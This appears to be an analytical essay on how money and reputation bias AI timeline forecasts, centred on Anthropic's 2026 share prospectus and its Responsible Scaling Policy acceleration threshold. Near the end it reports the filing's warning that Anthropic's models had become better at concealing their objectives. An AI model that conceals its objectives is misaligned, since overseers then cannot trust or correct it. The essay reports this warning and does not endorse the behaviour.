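| Charities whose donors worry about AI | Belief that the danger is serious and close | Early dates and high estimates of risk |
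| Sceptics with books, newsletters or rival methods | Doubt about the AI industry | Late dates and little credit for new models |

Most of these groups also have opposing motives. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to play down how fast its systems are improving. A forecasting charity loses its value to careful donors if the dates it predicts keep turning out wrong. Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the work on AI risk, has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose participants include many sceptics of that risk.

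The pressure on sceptics gets less attention because less money is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil* and later renamed their newsletter after their thesis that AI is a normal technology. The new name makes the thesis awkward to drop, as a website's name does when it includes the year 2027. Marcus has spent years building a readership that expects him to criticise language models, and he could lose some of those readers if he announced that the models had led to AGI.

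Aschenbrenner's financial interest is unusually direct. He disclosed in "Situational Awareness" that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year. He gains if other investors come to share his view after he has bought, so he has a reason to persuade them. Unlike most essayists, he also loses money if he is wrong.

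But the fund's returns support only part of his argument. Shares in chipmakers and power companies rise when companies build data centres, whether or not those data centres automate AI research. A better check is to compare what he writes with what he owns, which is possible because US rules make large fund managers disclose their holdings of listed American shares every quarter. If he sold most of his AI holdings while still predicting an intelligence explosion, readers would have good reason to ask why.

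### Do the people raising money give the shortest dates?

Some academics told Barfield in 2025 that company leaders' predictions were a way to capture attention. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". The dates the leaders predicted fit this explanation fairly well. Musk and Amodei, whose companies needed outside capital, gave some of the earliest dates, while Hassabis, whose laboratory can draw on Google's profits, gave a later one.

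There are clear exceptions. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by the time he told Patel in November 2025 that AI able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away. LeCun left Meta around the same time to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he now has a financial reason to call them a dead end. Kokotajlo, who works at a small non-profit, gave earlier dates than many people who were raising billions. He and Lifland have the same donors, yet their median forecasts for AGI were about four years apart at the start of 2026.

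Even a perfect correlation between fundraising and early dates wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If he is right, people should predict early dates before they join an AI company and keep predicting them after they leave. If the job itself changes their predictions, the dates should move earlier when they join and drift back after they leave.

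Kokotajlo's record mostly fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, his median was already 2029. It moved to 2027 soon after he joined, which also fits the other explanation. But after he resigned in April 2024, it stayed at 2027 for the rest of the year. He is only one person, and he may have kept friends and habits of thought from OpenAI. A survey that followed researchers as they joined and left AI companies would be a much better test.

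The company leaders' predictions were also more accurate than one would expect given their motives. Todd found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, so dismissing them as salesmen would have misled a reader.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus is a good case for studying these pressures because the company was addressing investors, regulators and safety researchers at once. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Eight days later, it replaced this in a second amendment, stating that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

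Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the earlier rate, subject to these conditions:

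- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so one year at double speed must do the same.

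| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits the threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and describes the faster pace as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | It specifies that progress in AI must double, rather than researchers' productivity |
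| July 2026 | It rules out cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI is helping |
| 2 November 2026 | The prospectus says Anthropic may imminently meet the threshold |
| 9 November 2026 | The document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model probably doesn't meet it |
| 10 November 2026 | The prospectus says Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

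The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The changes in April and July both made the threshold harder to meet, or at least ruled out easier readings of it. Doubling researchers' productivity is easier than doubling progress. The July change matters if ideas get harder to find. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because progress has not accelerated.

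Anthropic announced both changes and gave reasons. It had a good reason for the July change, which was to make the threshold capture the start of a self-reinforcing process. Its descriptions of the April change are not quite consistent. On its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither of that month's two updates significantly changed the substance. In the changelog inside the policy, it also played down their significance, but wrote that the threshold update "involves some substantive changes".

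The timing of the July change is more awkward. It took effect on 8 July, five weeks after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the prospectus. That was also one week before the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the threshold, so Anthropic changed the definition when the result was close. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it. And if Anthropic had changed the definition to avoid meeting the threshold, it would have had little reason to declare four months later that it had done so.

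#### The cost of meeting it

Meeting the threshold still brings obligations, but fewer than it might have under earlier versions of the policy. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its own models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats.

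Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, says the company always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought they were binding. The argument about rivals may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when its stricter promises were winning it goodwill.

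Anthropic still has one commitment that could be expensive. It promises to delay development as needed if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model at this level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This gives Anthropic a reason to conclude, when applying its safety policy, that its rivals are close behind, even though it also has a reason to tell investors that it is ahead. Readers can compare what it tells investors about its lead with what it concludes under the policy.

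#### The appeal to investors

Faster research can sound like good news to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original October filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with the company losing to its rivals if it failed to build such AI. He also thought the filing played down the danger. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first amendment to the filing, relays the sceptics' point that a prospectus is partly promotion, so the warning might be a sales pitch.

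According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments to finance, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Seventeen days after the first amendment, the company sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, though nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without the warnings.

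#### The law

Misleading statements in a prospectus carry more legal risk than a chief executive's vague remarks on a podcast. American investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over false or misleading statements in the registration documents, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The statutory protection that covers many corporate forecasts doesn't extend to initial public offerings. Anthropic would therefore have risked lawsuits if it had made up the acceleration to sell shares.

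The same law encourages companies to list more risks, because they are more likely to be sued for leaving one out than for listing one too many. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Any single warning among so many is weak evidence of what the company most fears.

Companies can also be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Federal appeals judges have let shareholders' suits against Alphabet and Facebook go ahead on that ground. The risk of such suits could explain Anthropic's changes in wording. In October it warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened. The change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" follows the same pattern. Lawyers' caution would produce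 such edits, but so would new evidence, and METR's assessment came out between the two amendments.

Other disclosures were plainly unwelcome to a company looking for customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the filing's warnings that Anthropic's models had become better at concealing their objectives, that its dispute with the Pentagon might drive customers away, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. These warnings support the view that the filing was more than an advertisement, though the law required Anthropic to disclose serious risks.

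Anthropic's earlier statements don't fit well with the theory that it exaggerates AI's progress to attract investors. In August, after the draft prospectus had been submitted, its public risk report made the acceleration sound smaller than the private version did. In the spring, METR reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's evidence for a very low risk from automated research was inadequate. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Both reports made AI's contribution to research look smaller or less certain, while a company exaggerating for investors would want the opposite.

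Anthropic may have been avoiding regulation in August and courting investors in November. But someone who assigns it a new motive whenever its statements change could explain anything it might have said.

### Signals that cost something

A statement is more convincing if someone who didn't believe it would have lost something by making it. Statements against interest are the most common kind. Suppose the head of an AI company would announce an early date with 90% probability if the evidence supported it and 60% if it didn't, and would otherwise announce a late date, which would disappoint his investors. An early announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it should raise a reader's probability that the early date is right from 20% to 27%. A late announcement is four times as likely when the evidence is against the early date (40% against 10%), so it should change her estimate more,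 lowering it from 20% to about 6%.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, which went against its own interest, at least with investors. Criticizing Anthropic's redactions went against METR's interest too, because METR depends on companies for access.

A bet is costly only if the stakes matter to the bettor. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 should think he has at least a 25% chance of winning, but he might also be willing to pay $100 for the publicity. Marcus's bet with Brundage puts both men's reputations at stake as well as their money, and their reputations probably matter more to them.

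Another problem with bets about catastrophe is that nobody can collect after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal was worth taking only if he put the chance of doom at 35% or more. If his alternative was a loan at 5.5% above inflation, the deal was worth taking even if he saw no danger. The bet is good evidence that both men were willing to put their disagreement on record, but weak evidence of how confident either was.

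Kokotajlo gave a much more expensive signal when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose his vested equity as a result. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested equity, so he kept it. His refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose the equity at the time.

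His refusal is strong evidence that he thought he might need to criticise OpenAI and valued being free to do so more than the money. It is weaker evidence for his timeline, because someone who expected AGI in 2040 could have refused for the same reason, and people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. But the refusal does make it hard to argue that he adopted his views for money.

Published corrections are easier to find than sacrifices on that scale, and they count for more when they weaken the author's case. When the AI 2027 team corrected its model, the median moved 27 months later, which weakened the headline claim. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping an early promise without highlighting the change on its policy's history page. After publication, Obsolete added that a marked-up document linked from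 that page did discuss the change. This weakened the charge of secrecy, and it is a reason to trust the rest of the article a little more. Similarly, after its spring review, METR published both its original assessment and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original.

### What a motive can't settle

A motive that stays the same can't by itself explain a change of view. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and in both years it depended on donors who worry about AI. Something else must have changed, and the evidence is the obvious candidate. A motive can still affect what people choose to read and how far they revise their views, so it is more useful for explaining why a forecast hasn't changed, or why it changes more after welcome news than unwelcome news.

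An incentive also has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Anthropic would profit if investors believed that AI was accelerating its research, and AI may be doing so. The financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Anthropic based its November determination on expected future models, without specifying which models, how much acceleration or when. METR lists forecasts for those models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept from the public. The company could provide such evidence by leaving its forecasts with METR under seal and letting METR publish them once the models are out. Readers could then compare the predictions with the results, whatever they think of Anthropic's reasons for making them.
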